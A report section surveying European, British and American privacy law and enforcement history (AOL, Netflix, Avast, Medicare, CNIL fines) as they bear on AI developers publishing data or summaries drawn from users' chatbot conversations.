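With written summaries, however, tightening Urania's budget from 17 to 14 removed only 11% of the summaries but more than a third of the topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but their tests could not show which. Unusual conversations like Ruth's are likely candidates. A researcher who sees a blank cell in a table knows that the company withheld something, but has no such sign when a cluster is missing.

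## What privacy law already requires of these releases

Privacy law already limits what AI developers can publish about their users, though it rarely sets a minimum group size. In Europe, Britain and much of the United States, most privacy duties stop applying once data no longer identifies anyone. Legal definitions of such data differ most over whose knowledge counts when deciding whether someone can be identified, and over whether a contract can make up for weak protection in the data itself.

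### The European test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information, so its definition of anonymity works as a release standard. A developer can freely publish anonymous figures about European users, but it needs a legal basis such as consent to publish personal data, and usually explicit consent to publish health information.

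To decide whether someone is identifiable, a publisher must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the publisher or by anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that a method may not count if it is illegal, practically impossible or disproportionately laborious, so that the real likelihood of identification is insignificant. The likelihood doesn't have to be zero, but the GDPR sets no numerical threshold.

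In September 2025 the CJEU ruled that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) found that the agency should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court said the comments might be anonymous in Deloitte's hands if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote them. But the agency knew who wrote the comments when it collected them, so it had to inform those people whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court sent the case back to the lower court.

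A chatbot company can link conversations to accounts, so the conversations remain personal data for the company however well it disguises them for others. It must also tell users who may receive them. A summary drawn from those conversations can still be anonymous for the people who read it.

Replacing names with codes seldom makes detailed records anonymous. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, describes a February 2026 ruling by France's highest administrative court on GERS, a company that sells health statistics. One of its databases linked 13.4 million medical consultations to 4 million patient codes. It included patients' ages, sex, illnesses and medicines, as well as dates and details that pointed to the doctor. The court held that the data was personal whether or not anyone had identified a patient. A chatbot log that groups each user's conversations under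 a code has much the same structure.

### Which readers a publisher must consider

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on anonymity, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The draft updates the 2014 opinion that Cohen and Nissim criticized for concluding that k-anonymity prevents singling out. Under the draft, a publisher first works out who could get the data, then judges whether the data is anonymous from the position of each.

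Anyone could read a public release. The Board cites a case about a press release in which the EU's anti-fraud office described a scientist without naming her. Because the office wrote it for journalists, the CJEU held that the test of whether she was identifiable had to allow for investigative reporters, who research better than the average person. The same reasoning would apply to the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on single accounts. If a report on a European user were detailed enough for a reporter or a colleague to recognize the person, it would be personal data, and the company would have to justify publishing it.

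The Board's list of possible readers also includes partners, friends, neighbors, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and criminals. It warns publishers against relying on a "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to prove and can change. A publisher may still weigh the resources an attack would take against the value of what the attacker would learn. Anthropic can therefore argue that planting accounts isn't worth the effort, but it would have more trouble arguing that nobody would want to look for Ruth.

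The Board expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and advises publishers to reassess old data periodically. Anonymous data becomes personal again if identification becomes too likely. Reassessment comes too late to help once thousands of people have downloaded a file.

### The three criteria applied to nine chatbot users

Under the draft guidance, data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. The GDPR would not normally protect Ruth in Nebraska, so suppose the ten invented chatbot users lived in the EU and the company published the nine-row file with k = 3.

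| Criterion | Requirement | Nine-row file |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Fails for four people |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record elsewhere | Fails once the second file is out |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person | Fails for Ruth, Dana and Luis |

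The isolation criterion is stricter than k = 3 in one respect, because it counts every column, including the main topic. Tom, Neil and Sara match on age band, ZIP code and sector, but each has a different topic, so each row is unique. Owen's row is also unique, because he asked about a visa while Maya and Priya were looking for work. Ruth's row passes because it is identical to Dana's and Luis's.

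The table uses the summary of the linkage criterion from Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. A stranger with only the nine-row file and a directory of local electricians could narrow Tom down to three rows, which is too many for a likely match. The company's second file changes this result because each file contains only one divorce, which links Tom's two rows.

Ruth's row fails the inference criterion because a client who knows she is in the file learns that she asked about her health. The conclusion is specific because it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful because it could affect her and comes from her data rather than from general knowledge. The Board suggests testing whether a conclusion comes from a person's data by removing their record, producing the release again, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Without Ruth, her group has two members, too few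 for k = 3, so the company would have had to merge or delete it. Differential privacy limits how much the releases with and without a person's record can differ, but the Board does not set a value for ε.

A publisher whose data fails a criterion can still show that no realistic reader could identify anyone. The Board's example is a research institute that keeps a table of patients under tight security. People who know that a particular patient is in the table are very unlikely to see it, so the institute can discount them. A company that puts a file on the internet can't discount such people, because anyone can open the file.

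Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation, one identifiable person is enough to make a published file personal data. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reads the draft as letting a company judge each record separately. The Board does distinguish anonymous records from personal ones, but it treats a dataset containing both as personal unless the holder handles them separately, and a single download combines them.

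In another respect the draft is more lenient than Cohen and Nissim, who counted correct guesses that the attacker couldn't confirm. The Board gives the example of someone who correctly infers one employee's salary from a company dataset but can't tell whose salary they got right, and doesn't treat that as identification. The attacker would need enough confidence to treat a particular person differently. Annamalai and colleagues' attack justified that much confidence, since it was right every time it named a disease for someone.

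None of the three criteria contains a minimum group size. A national count of 12,000 people who asked about their health would pass easily, while a count of six vets who all did so would fail. For counts in between, the publisher has to argue that the data is anonymous and keep a record of the argument. The Board also tells companies to explain to users that they turn personal data into anonymous data, and not to use words such as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. OpenAI reserves a right in its policy to use anonymous data for any purpose, but in Europe regulators and courts can overrule the company's view of what is anonymous.

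### The EU's number for search data

The 1,000-user minimum for Google's search data comes from a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. The European Commission set the minimum in a July 2026 decision. According to its *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026), 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

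Google had previously used a much lower number but removed far more data. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* (2026), it shared a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of all searches. Only one company licensed the data. The Commission applies its number to the details around a query, such as location and device type, and screens the words separately, withholding queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms such as names and street addresses. The choice of what to count matters more than the number, and a standard that set only a number would leave that choice to the company.

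The method would not transfer well to chatbot conversations. Ruth's message would probably be too long to pass. If she split it into short questions about calving, neurologists and selling a practice, each could pass because it would use only common words. Google's rules prevent rivals from joining most of a person's searches together. In its chatbot-style search mode, Google has to share only the first query of a session, and the measures do not yet apply to Gemini. Stalla-Bourdillon doubts that removing names and coarsening a few details can make free text anonymous as searches increasingly look like chatbot prompts.

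The Commission also relies on contracts and independent audits to make the remaining risk insignificant. Alphabet, Google's parent company, objected that contracts can't make identifiable data anonymous. It also said its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the draft rules, which the Commission later revised. Alphabet had a commercial interest in the outcome and paid some of the people who responded to the public consultation, but its legal objection still needs an answer. The privacy regulators' draft treats contracts only as a complement to technical protection, because the parties can change or ignore them. The Commission answers that its technical measures remove most of the risk. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission hits the nail on the head* observes that the Commission's narrower reading of "anonymised" allows some personal data through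 to keep the data useful.

That compromise depends on a closed group of recipients. Google's rivals must pass an audit before receiving the data, must keep it separate from their own, and may not try to identify anyone. A developer that publishes data publicly has none of these controls, so having 1,000 people share the same few details would not by itself make a public file anonymous.

### What could still change in Europe

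The consultation on the draft guidance closed on October 30, 2026, and the Board has to consider the responses before it adopts a final version. Judging from earlier guidelines, Sidley expects the Board to keep much of the text.

EU lawmakers are debating the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One amendment would have stated that information isn't personal data for one organization merely because another could identify the person. Another, a new Article 41a, would have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stops being personal, which could have led to an official minimum group size. The Council of the EU, where national governments sit, deleted both and drafted a separate article on coded data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported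 in October 2026 that the Council had agreed to keep the existing definition.

Final negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyzed more than 1,000 privacy amendments that members had proposed. The Commission's definition would have made little difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which can identify their own users. It would have mattered more to a university lab that received coded conversations from these companies and wanted to pass the data on.

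### Britain's motivated intruder

Britain kept the GDPR's definition when it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, added the motivated intruder test that Anthropic borrowed for its August release. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge of anyone in the data but may search public sources, question people who might know more, or advertise for information. The regulator doesn't assume the intruder has specialist skills or breaks the law. The test has no minimum group size.

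An intruder who has never heard of Ruth could still find her from her full message, mostly by phoning ranchers to ask about a vet who took over from her father-in-law. The test is therefore stricter than its starting point suggests, but a publisher who considers only this intruder could overlook a client who already knows that Ruth uses the chatbot. The European draft's list explicitly includes friends and neighbors, as well as criminals, whom the British test leaves out.

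In February 2026 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the retailer DSG had a duty to protect payment card data even from people who couldn't identify the cardholders, because DSG itself could identify them. Hackers had taken data from more than 5.6 million cards, in most cases a card number and expiry date without a name. An AI developer that publishes safe summaries would likewise have to protect the conversations behind them, even from thieves who couldn't tell whose they were.

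### The Federal Trade Commission's three-part test

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and no federal rule sets conditions for publishing a chatbot company's user data. HIPAA applies to a patient's neurologist but normally not to a chatbot the patient consults.

The nearest thing to a federal standard is a test that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed in a 2012 report on privacy. It treats data as outside the report's privacy recommendations if the company does three things:

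- It takes reasonable steps to de-identify the data, enough to be justifiably confident that nobody can reasonably link it to a particular person or device.
- It publicly commits not to re-identify the data.
- It contractually forbids anyone who receives the data to re-identify it.

The report is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by failing the test. The FTC's power comes from an older ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises that its published data is de-identified when a reader can easily find people in it, the FTC can treat the promise as deception. A company that promises less is less exposed to this charge. Anthropic told Li that its redactions of the scientists' interviews were a courtesy and not a privacy safeguard, which also limited, perhaps unintentionally, what it could be accused of promising.

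The contract requirement suits a company that shares data with a few partners, but it works badly for a public download, because the publisher doesn't know who has the file and can't easily enforce terms against someone who got a copy from a friend. European regulators treat contracts as a supporting safeguard at most, whereas the American test makes a contract one of its three conditions. The same transcripts could therefore count as de-identified in the United States and as personal data in the EU.

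### California's definition

California wrote the FTC's approach into its Consumer Privacy Act. Under the act, information is de-identified if nobody can reasonably use it to infer something about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify it, and bind recipients by contract. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and many of these laws, including Nebraska's, have similar terms.

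Unlike HHS's Safe Harbor, which discourages testing, California's definition allows a business to try to re-identify its own data to check whether its method works. Anthropic could therefore commission the Imperial team's test without breaking its commitment.

The act has a separate category for aggregate information, which describes a group and cannot reasonably be linked to any consumer or household. The act requires no contract with recipients of this information, so OpenAI can publish the Signals tables under a license that lets anyone copy them. The category has no minimum group size, but its definition would not easily cover a table in which all six vets in an area asked about their health. De-identified individual records do not count as aggregate information, so a developer couldn't use this category for transcripts.

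Data that fails both definitions is personal information. The business must give notice of what it does with the data and honor requests to delete it or stop selling it, but the act doesn't generally prohibit a disclosure that the business has described in its privacy notice. California's definitions therefore determine which duties apply and limit what a company may publish only indirectly.

### The Justice Department's bulk-data rule

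The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, does set numerical thresholds. It restricts deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' data. The rule covers bulk data even if the holder has anonymized, de-identified or encrypted it, so it can apply to data that every test above would treat as de-identified.

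| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Certain linked personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

Unlike a minimum group size, these thresholds restrict data about many people rather than few. Health conversations from 20,000 users would pass almost any minimum but would come under the bulk-data rule, while conversations from 200 users would not. The government is concerned that a foreign state could combine a large de-identified dataset with other records, or use it to study Americans as a group. A minimum group size does not protect against the second danger, as the 1942 tables of Japanese Americans showed.

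A developer that licensed de-identified health conversations from 20,000 Americans to a laboratory in Beijing would almost certainly break the rule. Posting the same file free for everyone, including that laboratory, might not break it, because the rule is mainly aimed at sales, licenses and other commercial arrangements. It also excludes data that is already widely available to the public. The rule therefore does little to limit publication, but a developer that wants to share detailed data with vetted researchers abroad would have to check who they work for.

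### The order to hand over 20 million chat logs

With no federal rule to apply, a judge had to decide what protection was enough for the largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations to outsiders. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles. They wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for ordinary users, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case.

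In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying information. She refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Wang relied on three protections: OpenAI had reduced tens of billions of stored conversations to 20 million, it would de-identify them, and a protective order limited who could see them and how they could be used.

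Together these amount to a release standard for one case. It includes no minimum group size, which no full transcript could meet, and no measured limit on risk. As in Anthropic's studies, sampling gives any one person the most protection. If OpenAI held 20 billion conversations (an invented figure within the range), each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. Sampling protects users as a whole much less. If private details were as common in OpenAI's conversations as in the shared ones that Mollaeefar and colleagues collected, about 8%, 1.6 million of the 20 million sampled conversations would have contained some before OpenAI's software went through them.

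A rancher could still recognize Ruth's message without names or addresses, so the main protection for a conversation in the sample is the court's control over the readers. A lawyer who misused the logs would face penalties for disobeying a judge, a stronger deterrent than a website's terms of use. The order is therefore reasonable for a closed disclosure but would be a poor precedent for a public one, because a developer that cited it to defend publishing "de-identified" transcripts would be relying on de-identification, the weakest of Wang's three protections.

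### A publication rule and the First Amendment

If Congress or a state set a release standard for AI developers, a developer could challenge it as a restriction on speech. The most relevant precedent is the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Pharmacies record which doctor prescribes which drug. Data companies bought these records without the patients' names and sold reports to drug makers, whose salespeople used the reports to choose which doctors to visit and what to say. Vermont prohibited pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug makers from using them for marketing, unless the doctor agreed.

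The Court struck the law down by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, relied on the principle that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech". Vermont had singled out one kind of speaker, drug makers, and one kind of message, marketing, so it had to show at least that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was designed to fit that interest. The majority found that the law did not protect doctors' privacy, since so many other people could still use the same records. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, considered the law an ordinary regulation of commerce that deserved much less scrutiny.

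A rule against publishing small counts would restrict speech more directly than Vermont's law did, because publication is the purpose of the data. It would also apply to AI developers but not to other companies with equally revealing records. However, the majority wrote that a law allowing disclosure in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances, such as HIPAA, would be a very different case. A release standard that applied to every publication of user data, whatever the findings, would resemble HIPAA more than Vermont's law. It would also let a developer report the same finding about a larger group.

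Exceptions would be the most vulnerable part of the rule. If it let companies publish detailed reports on accounts they had banned but not on users whom a chatbot had harmed, the government would be favoring one subject over another, which is close to what Vermont did. An exception for people who consent to publication would be safer because it depends on the user's choice, not on the report's subject.

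A developer could also challenge a fixed minimum in court by arguing that it restricts more speech than privacy requires. A minimum of 100, for example, would suppress a harmless count of twenty people who like swimming. A test based on actual risk, like the European one, fits the harm more closely, but it gives publishers less warning of what the law forbids, and vague limits on speech raise their own constitutional problems. A legislature could reduce both problems by setting a default number and letting publishers show that a smaller group is safe. HIPAA already has this structure in its Safe Harbor and Expert Determination methods.

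## How release rules have been enforced

To enforce any release standard, somebody would have to notice when a developer broke it, prove the breach and impose a penalty. Governments have tried to control other holders of personal data with prison terms, licenses and fines, and the people described in the data have sued. No prosecutor is known to have sought a prison term for anyone who published a badly protected table or file.

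### Prison terms for sworn staff

Anyone who has sworn the Census Bureau's oath and discloses what Title 13 protects faces up to five years in prison. FindLaw's *13 U.S.C. § 214* lists a fine of up to $5,000, although a general sentencing law lets judges impose up to $250,000 for any felony. CIPSEA, which covers data that other federal agencies collect for statistics, sets the same maximums of five years and $250,000. Britain's 2007 act allows up to two years in prison.

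Under the CIPSEA text on govinfo, the federal government's online legal library, a prosecutor must prove that the accused made the disclosure willfully and knew that the law prohibited it. The programmer who put the wrong kind of noise into a census file in 2010 met neither condition, and a review board that misjudges a table doesn't either. These laws fit an employee who leaks a questionnaire much better than one who publishes a count of one by mistake.

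Prosecutors do pursue deliberate leaks under related laws. In 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service, to five years in prison for giving news organizations the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. *18 USC Sec. 1905*, from TRAC, a project that collects federal prosecution records, counts two prosecutions in fiscal 2026 under the general ban on federal employees disclosing confidential information.

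The lack of cases against statisticians could mean that the threat of prison deters breaches, or that breaches stay hidden. Detection depends on the agency, whose own staff are the suspects. An agency can keep a disclosure secret for decades. Census officials gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans in 1943, and historians didn't publish the evidence until more than sixty years later. A wartime law allowed that disclosure, so there was nothing to prosecute.

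### Licenses and unannounced inspections

The National Center for Education Statistics lends researchers detailed files on students and schools under license. Its parent agency, the Institute of Education Sciences, may inspect a licensee's premises without warning and tells applicants that it probably will. Under the procedures in force in 2009, inspectors worked from a standard list of questions and toured the computer facilities. They checked whether researchers had used the data only at the licensed site, limited copying and returned the originals.

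Researchers must also report suspected breaches and send IES any publication based on the data before sharing it with anyone without a license. The agency can therefore stop a revealing table from being released.

IES can revoke a license for any violation, without having to show that anyone identified a student. It must first give written notice and 30 days to reply. For an unauthorized disclosure, prosecutors can seek five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for each occurrence, the same penalties as under CIPSEA. The IES manual lists the most common violations, so inspectors evidently find some, but revocations have attracted little public notice.

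This is the most complete system of enforcement in the record. The agency knows who has the data, can check on them, and can impose the penalty that matters most to them without going to court, but it needs staff to do so. The American Educational Research Association feared that the government would cancel the licenses. It later learned that they would continue, but urged researchers to request disclosure reviews early because IES had lost so many employees.

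A license gives the agency power because the researcher wants data that the agency holds. AI developers already hold their users' conversations, so a regulator would have nothing comparable to withdraw. Licensing would better suit outside researchers, such as the Stanford and Oxford groups that worked with Anthropic, if a developer ever gave them detailed records.

### Hospitals and the case nobody has brought

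HHS's Office for Civil Rights learns of HIPAA violations from patients' complaints and from breach reports that organizations must file. Penalties rise with the degree of blame, up to a little over $2 million a year for repeated violations of one provision. By the end of October 2024 the office had closed 152 cases with a settlement or penalty, totaling about $145 million.

None of these cases is known to have been brought over a file that a hospital had wrongly treated as de-identified. The published cases mostly involve stolen laptops, hacked servers and employees who looked at records without a reason. In one of the closest, the Texas hospital system Memorial Hermann paid $2.4 million in 2017 after it named a patient in a press release, with no attempt at de-identification.

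De-identification may have failed in cases that no one reported. A hospital that believes a file is de-identified has no reason to report a breach, and patients can't complain about a file they don't know they are in.

Sweeney showed that some hospital records identify people even without names. Washington State sold a file of such records for $50. Sweeney collected 81 news stories from 2011 about people hospitalized in the state and matched 35 of them to a single record. HIPAA did not bind the state agency that sold the file, so the agency paid no penalty, but it tightened access afterward.

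### Fines for claiming that data was anonymous

Regulators have had more success when a company falsely told people that their data was anonymous. The best-known case concerns Avast, a Czech antivirus company. According to the FTC, Avast collected its users' browsing histories and sold them to more than 100 buyers from 2014 to 2020 through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. When Avast described this at all, it said it shared the data only in aggregate and anonymous form. But some of the feeds gave each browser a unique code and could list every site it had visited, with exact times and the user's city.

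Some of Avast's contracts didn't prohibit buyers from identifying users, and others did so in wording that still let buyers add information about those users. Jumpshot's contract with Omnicom, an advertising company, expressly allowed Omnicom to match the data with data brokers' files, person by person.

The false promise was itself a deceptive practice, so the FTC did not have to prove that any buyer had identified anyone. Avast settled for $16.5 million. It also had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and anything Jumpshot had built from it, and stop selling browsing data from its own products for advertising. Each violation of the order could cost Avast up to $51,744. The FTC later sent 103,152 customers nearly $15.3 million, an average of about $148 each.

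The Czech data protection authority imposed a fine of 351 million crowns, about €13.7 million, for the same conduct over a few months in 2019, and called its decision final. It found that someone could re-identify at least some of the users, which was enough to make the data personal.

Prague's municipal court, the Městský soud v Praze (2025), agreed that Avast had broken the law but canceled the fine because the authority had not established how many people were affected. According to the full judgment, in its first decision the authority counted 435 million people, Avast's entire user base. On appeal, the authority's president replaced this with 100 million, a figure from Jumpshot's advertising, while accepting that Jumpshot had other suppliers. Avast estimated between 33 and 54 million. The authority must now determine the number and set a new fine.

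A regulator could avoid this dispute if the rules required publishers to record how many people each release covers. An AI developer could do that easily for a file it prepares itself.

French law gave the regulator, CNIL, a more direct route. Cegedim Santé, which sells software to doctors, collected records from a panel of them and passed the data, which it considered anonymous, to clients for research. CNIL's *Health data* (2024) explains that each record held details such as year of birth, height, weight, diagnoses and sick leave, under a code that linked all of a patient's visits to the same doctor. CNIL concluded that this was personal data, which Cegedim Santé could not lawfully process without authorization, and fined the company €800,000 because it had never applied.

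CNIL proved its case mostly from the list of columns and the linking code, without needing to name a patient. HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* reports that France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in February 2026, nearly five years after CNIL's inspections, along with the fines on two related companies, including GERS.

In May 2026 CNIL fined another health data company, IQVIA, €5 million. IQVIA had authorization, but CNIL found that it had broken the conditions, including those on security. IQVIA argued that its data was anonymous, citing the CJEU's 2025 ruling on coded data. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) rejects this argument, partly because IQVIA had itself sought permission to process the records as personal data.

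Denmark's case against the taxi company Taxa 4x35 was simpler. The company said it anonymized its booking records after two years, but it deleted only the customers' names and kept their phone numbers for another three years. Inspectors found 8,873,333 trips that should have been anonymous but whose addresses could still be linked to a customer by phone number, according to the EDPB's *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019).

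Danish courts set such fines, and in 2023 a district court fined Taxa 4x35 only 100,000 kroner, about a hundredth of a krone per trip. An appeal followed. Higher courts may be stricter. Littler's *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a district court fined a furniture company 100,000 kroner for keeping customers' details too long. The High Court raised the fine to 1.5 million, the full amount the regulator had asked for.

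All these companies sold the data, shared it with clients or kept it for themselves. Regulators have done much less when organizations have posted revealing files for anyone to download.

### AOL's search logs and Netflix's ratings

In early August 2006, researchers at AOL, then a large internet provider, posted a file for academics containing about 20 million searches that some 650,000 customers had made over three months that spring. The researchers had replaced account names with numbers, but each person kept the same number, so a reader could see all of that person's searches in the file.

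Bloggers soon found names, addresses and Social Security numbers in the searches. AOL took the file down within days, but others had already copied it. Two *New York Times* reporters looked at user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people named Arnold. They found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. She had also searched for illnesses, many of them for friends, so a reader who identified her could easily have concluded that she was ill.

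AOL apologized and said that nobody had vetted the release properly. Its chief technology officer resigned, and the company dismissed two employees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, asked the FTC to investigate, but the FTC never announced a case. Customers sued that September, and AOL settled in 2013 for up to $5 million, less than $8 for each person in the file.

Netflix published its data two months after AOL, with more care. To improve its recommendations, it offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but no names. Netflix assured them that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify their own records, because the file contained less than a tenth of its data and it had altered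 some entries.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas, tested that assurance. Their method gives each record a score for how well it fits what the attacker knows, with more weight on films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if

(best score − second-best score) / σ ≥ 1.5,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the person isn't in the sample, usually no record stands out, so the method makes no match. Sampling therefore gave much less protection than Netflix had assumed.

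An attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within two weeks could pick out that subscriber's record 99% of the time. The pair then compared the file with the public reviews of about fifty users of IMDb, a film website, and found two strong matches. In one, the best-matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the next best. The matched records included films that the reviewers had not discussed publicly, and a reader might guess their politics or religion from those films.

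Netflix finished the contest, awarded the prize in September 2009 and announced a second one, whose data would also include subscribers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. That December four subscribers sued, including a mother who had not told her community that she was a lesbian and feared that her ratings would reveal it. The FTC also raised concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the suit and canceled the second contest. It had published the first contest's data more than three years earlier, and copies still circulate.

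### Proving harm in court

Unlike most people, Netflix's subscribers could claim at least $2,500 each without proving a financial loss, under a 1988 law on video rental records. For everyone in the file, that would have come to $1.2 billion.

The University of Chicago's hospital gave Google the records of its adult patients from 2010 to 2016 for research on predicting medical problems. It removed names but left in dates of treatment and doctors' notes. Matt Dinerstein, a patient in 2015, sued both organizations in 2019, arguing that Google could identify him by comparing those dates with location data from his phone. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so he had to rely on other laws.

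The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against Dinerstein in 2023 because he had not suffered a concrete injury. He did not allege that Google had tried to identify anyone, and Google's agreement with the hospital prohibited it from trying. The court applied a requirement that the Supreme Court had tightened in 2021, in a case about a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could sue for damages over the false flags.

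Harm could be easier to show after a public release than after a private transfer, because strangers have already received the information. Ruth, the Nebraska vet, would still find it hard to show. She would have to discover that her message was in the file, prove that a rancher with no reason to help her had recognized her, and connect that to lost clients or a lower price for the practice.

Private suits work best when a law sets the damages in advance. They are least effective when the injury is only the risk of a harm that may never happen. The FTC and CNIL don't face this problem because they don't have to show that a particular person was harmed.

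### Australia's Medicare sample

On August 1, 2016, Australia's health department published the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, with some records going back to 1984. It had encrypted the ID numbers of patients and doctors, reduced birth dates to the year, shifted treatment dates by up to two weeks and removed some rare procedures.

The department also described its methods online. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, used that description and the file to reverse the encryption of the doctors' numbers. They told the department on September 12, and it took the file down. By then people had downloaded it about 1,500 times.

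The government's first public response came in late September, when the attorney general promised to make re-identifying published government data a crime. The bill he introduced in October set a maximum penalty of two years in prison and would have applied retroactively from the day after his announcement. It would not have covered most Australian universities, because they are established under state law, and the minister could have exempted other researchers. Critics objected that independent experts and journalists would still face prosecution for finding the government's mistakes.

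In December 2017 the Melbourne team reported that patients were identifiable too. A few ordinary facts, such as the dates a woman gave birth, often singled out a record without any decryption. Using public information, the team found unique records matching seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer.

The privacy commissioner found in March 2018 that the department had broken the Privacy Act, though unintentionally. The department gave a legally binding promise to improve its procedures and paid no fine. The bill lapsed when Parliament ended in 2019. The *Guardian* reported in 2020 that Teague had left the university after the health department pressured it over the team's work.

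### Laws against re-identification

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 made it a crime, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified personal data without the consent of the organization that de-identified it. The first draft made no exception for people who test whether data is safe, but the government added one after security researchers protested.

A tester now has a defense if the test is in the public interest and isn't meant to cause harm or distress. The tester must also notify the regulator or the organization, within 72 hours where feasible. Li would have met that deadline, having told Anthropic about the identifiable scientists the day after it published their interviews. The defense doesn't require permission from the organization, which would have reason to refuse if its file were poorly anonymized.

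California's 2020 ban on re-identification covers only patient information de-identified under HIPAA. It allows testing if the holder of the data hires the tester under a contract that forbids any other use and requires the tester to return or destroy the results. It also allows research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. A university scientist could therefore test a hospital file after an ethics review, but a journalist or hobbyist probably could not. The ban would not cover Ruth's messages to a chatbot.

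| | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Any de-identified personal data | De-identified patient data |
| Penalty | Criminal fine | Civil penalties |
| Uninvited testing | Allowed in the public interest, with prompt notice | Allowed only as regulated research |
| Testing for the data's holder | Allowed | Allowed under a restrictive contract |

No prosecution under the British offense is publicly known. Both laws share a weakness with the Australian bill. They are easiest to enforce against the people doing the least harm, because a researcher has to publish a match for it to be useful, while a neighbor, a stalker or a foreign intelligence agency won't announce one. A ban can still deter companies like Avast's buyers from identifying people on a large scale, since many employees would know about it.

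Even a well-drafted exemption leaves researchers at legal risk. In Britain, for example, a tester has to judge in advance whether a court would agree that the test was in the public interest.

### Who finds the failures

In eight of the ten cases below, people outside both the organization and the government exposed the problem.

| Case | Who exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AOL searches | Bloggers and reporters | Resignation, dismissals, settlement of up to $5 million |
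| Netflix ratings | Academics | Private settlement, second contest canceled |
| Washington State hospital stays | Academic | Tighter access |
| Australian Medicare sample | Academics | Binding promise, no fine |
| edX courses | Academic | Heavily redacted replacement |
| Anthropic's interviews | Academic | Clearer description of the data |
| Avast | Reporters | $16.5 million in the US, Czech fine undecided |
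| IQVIA | Television program, then complaints | €5 million |
| Cegedim Santé | Regulator's inspection | €800,000 |
| Taxa 4x35 | Regulator's inspection | Small fine, appealed |

TechRadar's *Avast hit with multimillion-euro fine for GDPR failure* credits the technology publications PCMag and Motherboard with revealing Avast's sales before a Spanish consumer group complained to regulators.

Outsiders exposed problems in all six files that anyone could download or buy. Regulators found two problems in records the public couldn't see. Outside scrutiny works when outsiders can get the data, but inspections are needed when they can't, and cluster summaries probably need both.

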